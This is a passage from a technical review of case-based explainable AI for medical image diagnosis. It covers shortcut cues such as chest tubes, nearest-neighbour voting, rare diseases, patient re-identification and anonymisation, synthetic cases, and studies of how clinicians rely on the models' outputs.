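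Two further tests were less encouraging. HierViT's attention maps, which show the regions that most influenced each attribute, followed the general outline of the nodule but only loosely matched the regions where the attributes were visible. In the second test, Gallée and colleagues made the diagnosis depend on a combination of attributes. An oval shape raised the malignancy score if the nodule had no internal structure and lowered it if it had one. The models they tested followed this rule only for nodules without internal structure. A model could therefore display prototypes with the correct shape and internal structure and still combine the two incorrectly when scoring malignancy.

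The artificial nodules are also easier than real scans because they come without the chest tubes, scanner noise and bedside equipment that a network could learn to rely on.

### A chest tube in every neighbour

A pneumothorax is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often drain it through a tube, which is plainly visible on an X-ray. If many of the pneumothorax images in an archive show treated patients, a classifier can use the tube as a shortcut. Han, Žigutytė and colleagues point out in *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* that a classifier is most useful before treatment, when there is no tube.

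Suppose an archive has 100 X-rays with a pneumothorax, 80 of which also show a tube, and 900 with neither. The encoder has learned a latent space in which the squared distance between two images increases by 9 if only one shows a tube, and by 1 if only one shows visible air. Other differences in anatomy raise or lower each squared distance by about 2.

| Archive images | Number | Distance² from patient A (tube, no pneumothorax) | Distance² from patient B (pneumothorax, no tube) |
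|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with a tube | 80 | 1 | 9 |
| Pneumothorax without a tube | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 900 | 9 | 1 |

Patient A has a tube after chest surgery but no pneumothorax. Her seven nearest neighbours will almost certainly all be treated pneumothorax patients, so the classifier raises a false alarm by seven votes to none. Patient B has a new, untreated pneumothorax. The 20 people like him are the closest group, but the 900 healthy people are hardly any farther away, and ordinary differences in anatomy mix the two groups. On average, fewer than one of his seven neighbours will have a pneumothorax, so the classifier misses his.

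The display is faithful in both cases, but it exposes the shortcut in only one. Patient A's X-ray shows a tube and a lung that has not collapsed, and the seven X-rays beside it also show tubes, so the radiologist has good reason to suspect that the tube drove the match. Beside patient B's X-ray she sees seven normal chests without tubes, which don't look odd because patient B has no tube either. Patient B is the one who needs treatment, but the radiologist has to find the thin line of air herself, even though the classifier has labelled the X-ray normal.

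If the shared feature is a scanner's noise pattern instead of a tube, the clinician may not notice it in the neighbours in either case. She may still reject a false alarm when the patient's brain is clearly healthy and the neighbours' brains are clearly shrunken. But if the patient is old and has some shrinkage, the match will look medically sensible. Age can also be the hidden cue, as the Alzheimer's data of Ijishakin and colleagues illustrate.

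Printing the scanner's make under each neighbour would help, though one display proves little on its own. If 80% of the Alzheimer's scans in the archive came from one make, all seven of seven Alzheimer's neighbours would come from it 21% of the time, even if the search ignored the scanner. If only 30% did, this would happen about once in 4,600 displays. A developer can count shared makes across many patients more reliably than a radiologist can notice them one patient at a time.

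A generative model can also help a developer find cues that nobody suspected. Han and colleagues trained a diffusion model that represents each image with a semantic code, using about half a million chest X-rays. They took an X-ray without a given disease, shifted its code until a classifier detected the disease, and decoded the result into an image. Some of the resulting images showed drains, wires and catheters as well as signs of disease.

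Three radiologists then searched real X-rays for the kinds of equipment that had appeared in the artificial ones. They found at least one kind in about 17% of 30 X-rays labelled pneumothorax, 42% of those with fluid around the lung and 82% of those with heart insufficiency. The equipment is therefore present in the data, but measuring how strongly it predicts each disease would require a count in X-rays of similar patients without the disease.

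### A planted shortcut

The surest way to test a method for finding shortcuts is to add a known shortcut to the training data. In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) drew a green dot on 90% of the melanoma images and 5% of the other skin lesion images used for training. On test images where the dot was on the other lesions instead of the melanomas, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 58.1%, about 25 points below normal.

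Their method uses learned concepts instead of cases. It looks for 144 recurring visual patterns in an image and adds up the evidence each one provides for each diagnosis. It then sorts the patterns into four to six scales, each contrasting two groups of diagnoses. Every piece of evidence goes to one or more scales and none is lost, so the scales add up exactly to the classifier's original scores, apart from a constant for each class.

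The dot affected 12 of the patterns, but 83% of the evidence it supplied for melanoma was at one end of a single scale. A second program, trained on medical images and text, compared that end with a list of terms and labelled it "a green dot". When Huang and colleagues removed the scale, balanced accuracy on the reversed images rose from 58.1% to 78.0%. This recovered most of the loss, though a classifier trained on images without dots scored about 85%. With a weaker shortcut, which appeared on 80% of melanomas and 10% of other lesions, the gain was 5.2 points.

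A nearest-neighbour search offers no comparable switch. Its cosine similarity also splits exactly into a sum of products, one for each number in the latent vector, but those numbers are unnamed and a cue can spread over many of them. A dermatologist would still notice green dots in a row of neighbours. *DDxBasis* has its greatest advantage with cues that are hard to see, provided that they are concentrated on one scale and that someone included them in the list of terms or in the records for each image.

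The method also revealed a real shortcut. Hospitals often take chest X-rays of very sick patients at the bedside, with the beam passing from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. One scale varied with the beam's direction. The classifier's AUC was 0.88 when the direction fitted the usual pattern for a disease and 0.66 when it didn't. But among standard X-rays, which are taken from back to front, the same scale varied with lung overinflation, so deleting it would probably also remove a genuine sign. Huang and colleagues leave the repair to future work.

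### Making the reason for a match visible

One way to bring a case-based classifier's measure of similarity closer to the clinician's is to tie each prototype to a named attribute. The results on artificial nodules suggest that models can learn to choose prototypes with the right attribute value.

Heatmaps on both images can show where the model found a match. The concept-based model of Huy and colleagues highlights the relevant region of the prototype's training image and colours the patient's X-ray according to its similarity at each point. A doctor can then see if the match came from a pacemaker rather than the lung. But the highlights may be in the wrong place, and they don't show which feature of the regions matched. Heatmaps also can't localise a match based on a noise pattern that covers the whole image.

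Showing several examples of each prototype helps viewers tell which feature matters. Elhadri and colleagues describe a network that represents each prototype by a group of patches instead of one. If the red-eye prototype had appeared beside black eyes with the same stripes, viewers could have ruled out the colour. They would still have to work out the common feature themselves, and if that feature is image compression, even six examples would not reveal it, because compressed images of wings look like any other images of wings.

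Clinicians can also correct the prototypes. Huy and colleagues had doctors delete prototypes that showed shortcuts, and the model then used the right part of the image more often, with hardly any loss of accuracy. Elhadri and colleagues describe another method that learns from people's preferences which prototypes to replace or give less weight, then retrains the network. Both methods work badly when a prototype mixes a sign of disease with a shortcut, because deleting the prototype removes both.

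Deleting cases also leaves the encoder unchanged. If the hospital in the pneumothorax example deleted the 80 X-rays with tubes from its archive, patient A's nearest neighbours would be healthy and the false alarm would disappear. Patient B's neighbours would not change, and the classifier would still miss his pneumothorax. Detecting it requires retraining the encoder on images in which the tube no longer predicts the disease.

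Huy and colleagues' model also lets a doctor correct it for a single patient. In their example, the model diagnoses fluid in the lungs, partly because it detects an enlarged heart. The doctor judges the heart normal and rejects the enlarged-heart concept, which sets all of that concept's similarity scores to zero. She also draws boxes around areas for the model to examine or ignore, and the diagnosis changes to tuberculosis. The correction removes an error if she is right about the heart, but if she is wrong, the new diagnosis incorporates her mistake and is no longer an independent check on her reading.

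## What the archive of cases must contain, and whose images it shows

The archive is part of a nearest-neighbour classifier, so a developer can change the classifier's diagnoses by deleting misleading X-rays, without retraining its encoder. An ordinary network stores what it learned from a training image in its weights, so correcting the image's label has no effect until someone retrains the network. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the correction takes effect with the next patient. A hospital can also add its own scans the same day, or remove the scan of someone who withdraws consent. But if the encoder was trained on that scan, its weights still reflect it.

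### One wrong label

Suppose the seven nearest neighbours of a patient's scan come from four healthy people and three people with Alzheimer's disease. If the archive wrongly lists one of the healthy people as an Alzheimer's patient, the classifier outputs Alzheimer's disease by four votes to three, when with correct labels it would have output healthy.

If 5% of the labels in a two-class archive are wrong and the errors are independent, they reverse about 16% of the votes that should split four to three, 2% of those that should split five to two and 0.02% of those that should be unanimous. Real errors are probably more clustered, because doctors tend to misread similar scans in the same way. Wrong labels can therefore lie close together in latent space and produce a unanimous wrong vote. Patrício and colleagues, citing another survey, warn that medical image data are scarce and often mislabelled.

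The neighbours can also help to find the errors. A program can compare each archive image's recorded label with those of its nearest neighbours and list the images whose label few of their neighbours share. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, did something similar with test images of handwritten digits and house numbers, looking for those that their neighbour-based classifier assigned, with strong support, to a class other than the recorded one. The examples they print are either mislabelled, such as a 4 recorded as a 9, or ambiguous.

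A scan's label is harder to check than a digit's, which anyone can check at a glance. If the label differs from those of similar scans, it may be wrong, or the scan may show an unusual form of the disease. Relabelling an unusual scan would remove the one example that a later patient with the same form needs, so a doctor should check the original patient's records before the label is changed.

### Rare diseases

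When the seven nearest scans vote between two classes, a disease needs four votes to be diagnosed. If the archive holds only three scans of the disease, it can never be diagnosed. If the archive holds four, all four must be among the seven nearest. This happens 41% of the time if each scan has an 80% chance of being there, independently of the others.

One remedy is to give closer neighbours more weight, for example $1/d^2$ for a neighbour at distance $d$. Suppose two scans of the rare disease lie at distances of 0.2 and 0.25 from the patient's scan, and five scans of a common disease lie at 0.5. An unweighted vote favours the common disease by five to two, but the weighted vote favours the rare one, with 25 + 16 = 41 against 5 × 4 = 20. Weighting helps only if some of the few stored scans of the rare disease are close to the patient's, which is less likely when the disease varies widely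 in appearance.

Another remedy weights each vote by class:

$$w_c=\frac{\pi_c}{n_c},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of archive scans in class $c$ and $\pi_c$ is the share of the clinic's patients who belong to it. If the archive has 4 scans of the rare disease and 900 others, and 1% of the clinic's patients have the disease, each rare vote counts 0.0025 and each other vote 0.0011. Three rare neighbours then beat four others, while two narrowly lose to five. A developer who sets both shares to 50% instead lets a single rare neighbour outvote six others, which would cause many false alarms.

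Class-balanced retrieval takes the same number of neighbours from each class, say the nearest three, and compares their average distances. The larger class keeps some advantage, because the closest three of 900 scans tend to be nearer than the closest three of four. But the display improves, because the radiologist sees the closest examples of the rare disease even when the classifier outputs the common one.

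Generating extra scans is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion autoencoder to make synthetic slices with and without pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. The method draws new latent codes from the distribution of each class's real codes. They note that estimating this distribution requires enough labelled examples, which limits the method's use for very rare diseases. Even with 9,500 real slices showing a clot, adding synthetic slices to balance the classes did not improve an ordinary network's AUC, which was 0.865 with the mixture and 0.872 with real slices alone.

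### Scans unlike anything in the archive

The program finds seven neighbours for every scan, even a tumour scan when the archive contains no tumours, so it needs a way to recognise unfamiliar scans. The simplest is a distance threshold. A developer measures the distance from each archive image to the nearest image of another person, and sets the threshold so that 95% of these distances fall below it. If a new scan's nearest neighbour is farther away than the threshold, the program gives no diagnosis. About 5% of patients like those in the archive will also get no diagnosis, and people with rare diseases will be over-represented among them because few stored scans resemble theirs.

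The threshold works only if the encoder captures what is unfamiliar about the scan. Training an encoder to separate Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing does little to make it represent tumours, so it may place a scan with a tumour among those of healthy brains, at an ordinary distance.

Papernot and McDaniel look for unfamiliar inputs in several layers of the network instead of one. For each layer, their program finds the 75 training images whose activity in that layer is most similar to the new image's. For a candidate label $j$, it counts the neighbours in all layers that have a different label. This count, $\alpha(x,j)$, is high when the training data give the label little support. To judge whether it is unusually high, the program compares it with the counts for a separate set of calibration images, each computed with the image's true label:

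$$p_j(x)=\frac{\text{number of calibration images with a count of at least }\alpha(x,j)}{\text{number of calibration images}} .$$

The program outputs the label with the largest $p_j$, and that value is the credibility of the output. Suppose a network has three layers, which gives 225 neighbours, and 40 of them have a label other than "Alzheimer's". If 60 of 750 calibration images have counts of 40 or more, $p_j$ for "Alzheimer's" is 8%. If "healthy" has a lower $p_j$, the program outputs "Alzheimer's" with a credibility of 8%.

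On digits, house numbers and traffic signs, this method's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary network's. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit classifier pictures of letters, its average credibility was 6%, while the ordinary network assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 33%. When they gave the house-number classifier photographs of animals and objects, the averages were 15% and 52%.

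These tests were easier than a two-class diagnosis would be. Neighbours picked at random disagree with any given label 90% of the time when there are ten equally common classes, but only half the time when there are two. The credibility score also ignores distance. If all 225 neighbours of a tumour scan are labelled "Alzheimer's", the score is 100%, however far away they are. A distance threshold might catch that scan, so using both makes sense. A hospital can test them by submitting scans of diseases missing from the archive and counting how many the program rejects.

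### What identifies a person in a scan

Showing a case means showing another patient's image, and the anatomy in it can identify that patient even after the name is removed from the file. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 people. Their network determined whether two X-rays showed the same person with 95.6% accuracy. *Predicting demographics from meibography using deep learning* lists iris and retinal vein patterns among accurate means of identification.

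*Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images* (Ueda, Ogawa and Ishida, 2024) proposes using the same ability for a benign purpose, finding scans filed under the wrong patient.

A network that matches images can identify the person in an X-ray only if it is also given a named image of the same person. The risk of identification is therefore low when a radiologist views cases from her own hospital, and higher when hospitals share an archive or give the displayed cases to patients. For a rare disease, the diagnosis and the name of the hospital might be enough to identify someone without any image matching.

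### Removing the identity and keeping the disease

According to *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021), an altered image must still be readable to people, protect the patient's privacy, and keep the evidence that made the case useful as an explanation. Blurring an image protects privacy but can also hide the disease.

Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, trained a network that encodes a scan as three vectors, for identity, disease and everything else. During training, the program replaces one vector with another patient's, decodes the result into an image and encodes that image again. The loss penalises any change in the two vectors that were not replaced. A second network then generates identities unlike those of the patients in the training data, and the decoder combines a generated identity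 with the real patient's disease vector.

They compared it with two earlier networks. One, from 2021, copies the regions that matter for the diagnosis into the altered image at their original position, even if the anatomy around them has moved. The other, from Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso's *Disentangled Representation Learning for Privacy-Preserving Case-Based Explanations*, separates only identity and disease. They then used other networks to try to recognise the original patient and the disease, which was fluid around the lungs in the X-rays and glaucoma in the iris images.

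| Images | Version | Original patient recognised | Disease recognised correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Unaltered | 77.2% | 81.7% |
| Chest X-rays | Two vectors | 29.9% | 74.4% |
| Chest X-rays | Three vectors | 10.6% | 78.4% |
| Iris images | Unaltered | 81.8% | 90.0% |
| Iris images | 2021 network | 4.4% | 79.7% |
| Iris images | Two vectors | 0.3% | 61.5% |
| Iris images | Three vectors | 0.6% | 90.3% |

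The 10.6% for chest X-rays is about as low as it could be, since the recogniser also mistook 14% of unaltered X-rays for those of a different patient. But the recogniser was weak, missing 23% of the true matches, and training apparently adjusted the invented identities so that it would fail. A stronger network might recognise more patients.

The disease column shows only whether a network still assigned the right label. An altered X-ray with twice as much fluid would pass this test but would mislead a radiologist comparing severity. Montenegro and Cardoso did not ask clinicians to judge the images.

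### Synthetic patients from diffusion models

Later work generates whole new cases instead of altering real ones. In *Latent Diffusion Models for Privacy-preserving Medical Case-based Explanations*, Campos, Petrychenko and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 chest X-rays with and without an enlarged heart. They removed the 161 that a network judged more likely than not to show the same person as the most similar real X-ray. For each of five test X-rays, a radiologist ranked five synthetic and five real cases by relevance. The synthetic cases received 16.0 of the 32.5 points, almost half.

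In *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024), Latorre, Petrychenko and colleagues consider hospitals that train a shared classifier without exchanging images, so a doctor at one hospital cannot see the cases at the others. They used three public image collections in place of hospitals and trained a separate image generator on each. Their program then displayed the three most similar synthetic X-rays from each generator.

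One radiologist ranked the nine cases for each of five test images by disease severity. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with her ranking, the program averaged 0.87, compared with 0.63 for a ranking by structural similarity. She did not notice that the X-rays were artificial. Latorre and colleagues add that someone still has to confirm that the generators don't leak patients' identities.

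Thalhammer and colleagues rejected any synthetic code that was too close to a real one. They set the minimum distance so that only 5% of real slices have a nearest neighbour closer than it. However, the collection has about 230 slices per person, so many of those nearest neighbours were probably adjacent slices of the same chest. A synthetic code could therefore pass even if it was as close to a patient's slice as the adjacent slice from the same scan. A separate search compared 38,000 synthetic slices with 400,000 real ones and found no direct copies, which is more reassuring.

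Unlike these checks, differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any one patient's images can influence the generator, by adding noise during training. But according to Campos and colleagues, it works poorly on all but very small images, which would be of no use to a radiologist.

### When the case on the screen did not vote

Synthetic cases weaken the link between the display and the decision when they replace real cases that determined it. The Alzheimer's classifier bases its diagnosis on a vote among real scans, so a radiologist shown synthetic scans instead would no longer see the evidence that produced the diagnosis. The systems of Campos and colleagues and Latorre and colleagues retrieve cases after the output has been produced, so real cases would not have determined it either.

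A developer could let the synthetic scans vote instead. The display would be faithful, but a synthetic scan's label is only the class that the generator was set to produce. The radiologist in the study by Campos and colleagues disagreed with the label, or could not decide, for 29% of the synthetic X-rays and 24% of the real ones. Thalhammer and colleagues found that signs of a clot did not appear consistently in their synthetic slices. A slice without those signs can still be useful among thousands in a training set, but as one of seven neighbours it would add a vote for a disease that it does not show.

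Altered copies of real scans stay more closely linked to the diagnosis, because each copy comes from one scan used in the vote. The developer can also encode the copies and repeat the vote with them. If the diagnosis changes, the alteration removed something the classifier relied on.

Even an altered copy that passes this test may have to appear without the patient's medical record. Bektaş and Gönen prefer prototypes that correspond to real patients because they give access to that record. A biopsy result or a second scan a year later can show whether the original diagnosis was right, and a wholly synthetic patient has neither. A hospital could show the real cases to its own doctors and reserve altered copies for people outside the hospital.

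## Whether similar cases help clinicians judge the model

The purpose of showing doctors similar cases, whether real or altered copies, is to help them decide when to accept the classifier's diagnosis. The fourth premise is that clinicians who see these cases accept correct diagnoses and reject wrong ones more often than they would without the cases. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether this is true.

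### Following the model and overruling it

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A clinician who follows an incorrect output over-relies on the model, and one who overrules a correct output under-relies on it. The table shows how two clinicians, A and B, might respond to a model that sorts 100 patients into two classes, 80 of them correctly.

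| | Model right (80 patients) | Model wrong (20 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows | Appropriate: A 68, B 80 | Over-reliance: A 8, B 20 |
| Clinician overrules | Under-reliance: A 12, B 0 | Appropriate: A 12, B 0 |

Both clinicians diagnose 80 patients correctly. B accepts every output from the model, so the hospital would get the same diagnoses without her. A overrules 12 of the model's 20 wrong outputs, which corrects them because the task has only two classes, but she also overrules 12 correct outputs.

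What distinguishes them is how differently they treat right and wrong outputs. A follows 85% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, a gap of 45 percentage points. B follows all of both, so her gap is zero. If $q$ is the share of outputs that are right, and $f_r$ and $f_w$ are the shares of right and wrong outputs that a clinician follows, her accuracy is

$$q f_r+(1-q)(1-f_w).$$

Suppose that similar cases only make clinicians more willing to follow the model, so that $f_r$ and $f_w$ both rise by 10 points. The gap between them stays the same, so clinicians are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. But if the model is right 80% of the time, accuracy still rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points. A researcher who measured only average accuracy would wrongly conclude that the cases help clinicians check the model.

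Stated trust is an even worse measure, because B could report more trust than A. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten studies of clinicians in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. The reviewers caution that more trust is not a benefit in itself.

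An experiment also needs to compare the model's output alone with the same output shown beside similar cases. If clinicians first work unaided and then see the output and the cases together, we can't tell which of the two made the difference. A single figure for over-reliance also lacks the comparison it needs. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and found that half of them trusted false diagnoses across the kinds of explanation tested. That is worrying, but we can't tell whether the explanations made the problem better or worse without knowing how many physicians would have trusted the same diagnoses without them.

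### Prototypes for estimating the age of a fetus

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with a version of ProtoPNet. The model estimates gestational age, the time since the start of a pregnancy, from an ultrasound image of the fetal head. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar (a doctor training in obstetrics) estimated the age in 65 images in three stages. They worked without the model in the first stage and saw its estimate in the second. In the third, they also saw prototypes, with heatmaps of where each one matched.

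| | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The weight of advice measures how far a reader moves towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}.$$

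A sonographer who first estimates 24 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 28 and settles on 27 has a weight of 0.75, because she moved three of the four weeks toward the model's estimate. Measuring only agreement would overstate readers' reliance on the model, because they agreed with it 35% of the time before seeing its estimates.

Because an age estimate is rarely exactly right, Nicolson and colleagues count a reader's reliance on the model as appropriate if she uses its estimate when it is better than her own, or doesn't use it when it is worse. This definition depends on her decision to rely on the model, not on whether her final estimate improved.

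The model's estimates helped a great deal, but the experiment detected little further benefit from the prototypes. Of the differences between the last two columns, only the small rise in confidence was statistically significant. The published averages and spreads imply a margin of error of about 5 days either way for the effect of adding prototypes, so the prototypes could have reduced the error by more than six days or increased it by almost four. Appropriate reliance changed by 3.4 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

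The real uncertainty may be somewhat smaller, because the statistical test treated the readers in each stage as different people, and comparing each reader's own results across stages would usually be more sensitive. But every reader went through the stages in the same order and saw the same images, so practice could also account for some of the change at the last stage.

Individual readers differed widely from the averages. One agreed with 49% of the model's estimates before seeing the prototypes and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with every estimate in both stages, like clinician B in the example, so the prototypes never led them to reject one.

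Most of these readers relied on the model too little more often than too much. In the third stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The model's average error on these images was 9.4 days, and readers who saw its estimates and prototypes still did worse than the model alone. The task was unusual, though, because sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye. The hospital version of this model would be competing with those measurements.

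The prototypes also did not make the model seem more trustworthy. Average agreement with the statement "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale, though this could be chance. Readers were less comfortable with using such software in their own practice at the end of the experiment than at the beginning. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that what the prototypes showed did not match how the readers judged age themselves. If they are right, the prototypes failed partly because the third premise did not hold.

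Incomplete explanations could also have contributed, but Nicolson and colleagues took some care to avoid them. They displayed four prototypes per image and removed the network's weaker connections so that the top four accounted for 78.5% of the output on average, up from 43.1% in the original network.

Readers who said the explanations were helpful tended to be the ones whose errors fell in the third stage (correlation −0.74), but this may be due to chance. Nicolson and colleagues tested 47 such factors with ten readers, and about two would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Three passed, and two of those were nearly the same question about helpfulness. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. If the correlation is real, it suggests that clinicians can tell when prototypes help them, and a hospital could let each of them switch the display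 on or off.

*Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, reports an earlier pilot with a single clinician, whose error fell from 23.3 to 9.2 days with the model's predictions and by another 0.8 days with the prototypes. The predictions helped this clinician almost twice as much as they helped the average reader in the later experiment. In both studies, the prototypes added little. The predictions accounted for 95% of the total improvement in the pilot and 85% in the larger experiment.

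### Lung nodules that the model got wrong

The ultrasound experiment measured errors in days, so it did not sharply divide outputs into right and wrong. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) made that division in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*. They asked six radiologists to rate the malignancy of 36 lung nodules with help from Proto-Caps, and chose the nodules so that the model was wrong about half of them.

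For 12 of the nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's malignancy score. For another 12, they also saw its scores for attributes such as roundness and spiculation, and for the last 12, they saw a prototype for each attribute as well. In this version of Proto-Caps, the final layer computes malignancy from the vectors of the nearest prototypes, so the prototype nodules shown to the radiologists contributed to the output.

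When the model was right, the radiologists' accuracy improved as the explanations became more detailed. When it was wrong, their accuracy was about the same with attribute scores as with no explanation, but lower when prototypes were added. Since only the prototypes changed in that last comparison, the lower accuracy suggests that they led to over-reliance on the model. The radiologists followed the model more closely whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect if the prototypes mainly made it more persuasive.

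Their confidence stayed about the same across displays when the model was right but, more troublingly, tended to rise with fuller explanations when it was wrong. Cases that helped people judge the model would have lowered their confidence when it was wrong.

These results are fragile. Six radiologists each judged six wrong outputs per display, giving only 36 decisions for each comparison, and the three displays used different nodules, so one set may have been harder. The radiologists also saw a single slice instead of the full scan they can normally scroll through, and they had no patient history. Gallée and colleagues think this may have made the radiologists less confident and easier to influence.

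Five of the six participants said that the attribute scores helped them determine malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. Some described the explanations as a second opinion or a reminder of the criteria for malignancy. One said that the examples "can help to focus the radiologist's eye" on parts of the finding that she had missed at first. This is useful, but the examples would help in this way just as much if the model's diagnosis were wrong.

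Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Naiseh and others in which clinicians who prescribe chemotherapy responded similarly. The 41 participants saw recommendations based on tables of patient data, with several kinds of explanation, including similar examples. They found the examples easier to understand than most of the other explanations. They were also more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations.

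### Similar images that always agree with the diagnosis

The largest experiment so far, on skin disease, directly compared showing similar images with showing the model's output alone. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. The first showed only the prediction and the model's confidence. Each of the other three added either a heatmap, a set of similar images or a written explanation from a large language model.

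In one part of the experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The model was right about ten of the 12. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points, from their unaided decisions.

| Display | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
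| Heatmap added | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images added | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation added | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, similar images raised the share of right outputs that people followed by 2.3 percentage points and the share of wrong outputs they followed by 2.4. The second figure comes from the drop in accuracy on wrong outputs, because with only two possible answers, anyone who answers such a case incorrectly has followed the model. The gap between the two rates did not widen, so the gain in the last column comes from people following the model more often, not from better judgment of when it was right.

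Average accuracy still rose because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the model had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, adding the images would not have improved their accuracy. The differences between these displays are small. The 95% confidence interval for the overall gain is 3.9 to 8.7 points with similar images and 2.3 to 7.3 points with the prediction alone.

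The design probably contributed, because the program retrieved only images whose label matched the model's prediction. When the model mistook a mole for a melanoma, participants saw the mole beside several melanomas that resembled it, even if the most similar images in the archive showed harmless lesions. This display cannot show when similar images have different labels. By contrast, a display of all seven voting examples in the Alzheimer's classifier would include any whose labels differed from the diagnosis.

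In the other, much harder part of the experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of various skin diseases and typed up to three diagnoses. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without help, and the model's predictions raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points across the four displays.

The physicians gained most from the prediction alone. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) reports that they gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Written explanations helped physicians least of all the methods, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, so the gain with similar images must lie between those two figures. These results do not suggest that similar images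 made physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did.

Experienced physicians benefited from the model's help whether it was right or wrong, and Xu and colleagues conclude from this that they resist its errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, makes the more cautious claim that the influence of persuasive explanations fades "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

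The physicians had little accuracy to lose when the model misled them, because their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the model, whereas the lay participants started at about 70%. With the model's help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right about a third of the time, but the predictions they saw were right about 79% of the time. They would have more than doubled their score by entering the prediction every time, so they may have been under-relying on the model, much as the sonographers did.

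In both groups, participants who saw the model's prediction with the photograph from the start did worse when the prediction was wrong than those who first made their own diagnosis. Whatever kind of explanation a hospital prefers, it could therefore have clinicians record a diagnosis before the software displays anything.

### Examples that warn of a mistake

Similar cases can give a careful reader reason to doubt a model's diagnosis, such as when the patient's nearest neighbours have mixed diagnoses or don't look much like the patient. A heatmap or a confident written explanation would not provide these reasons in the same form.

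Some evidence for this comes from outside medicine. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and others (not the developers of ProtoPNet) in which non-experts made decisions about tabular data and short texts. Some saw which features had influenced the model, and others saw similar examples. Only the examples improved overall performance. According to Gallée and colleagues' summary, the examples gave people accurate signs that a prediction was unreliable and interfered less with their own intuitions about the answer.

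This is the most encouraging result for the fourth premise, because it concerns people's ability to recognise the model's errors and not just their willingness to follow it. It may not carry over to scans. Anyone can see that two short texts are about different things, but telling whether two lung nodules are alike in the ways that matter is a large part of what radiologists train for. The six radiologists in Gallée and colleagues' study got no warning of errors from the prototypes they were shown.

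### Similar cases without a diagnosis

A program can also avoid persuading clinicians of a wrong diagnosis by giving no diagnosis. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) asked 16 orthopaedists whether each of 18 spinal X-rays showed a fracture. After each answer, the program displayed three similar X-rays with known diagnoses, but no prediction of its own. Two of the diagnoses agreed with the doctor's answer and one did not. The doctor could then keep or change the answer.

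The doctors' accuracy was 78.8% before they saw the similar cases and 80.9% afterwards. They changed 16 of their 288 diagnoses:

| First diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 222 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 |

A difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.53). That test treats the two percentages as if they came from different sets of decisions. A better test uses only the 16 changes. If each were equally likely to go either way, a split of 11 to 5 or more uneven would occur about 21% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues also report an odds ratio whose confidence interval excludes 1, the value for no effect, but that is hard to reconcile with their p-value.

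The experiment provides little evidence about the fourth premise, because the doctors saw no model output that they could accept or reject. Their starting accuracy of 78.8% was without any help. The experiment tests whether similar cases are useful as reference material, and they seem to be useful occasionally. In 50 of the 61 cases where a doctor was wrong at first, seeing a similar X-ray with the opposite diagnosis did not change the answer.

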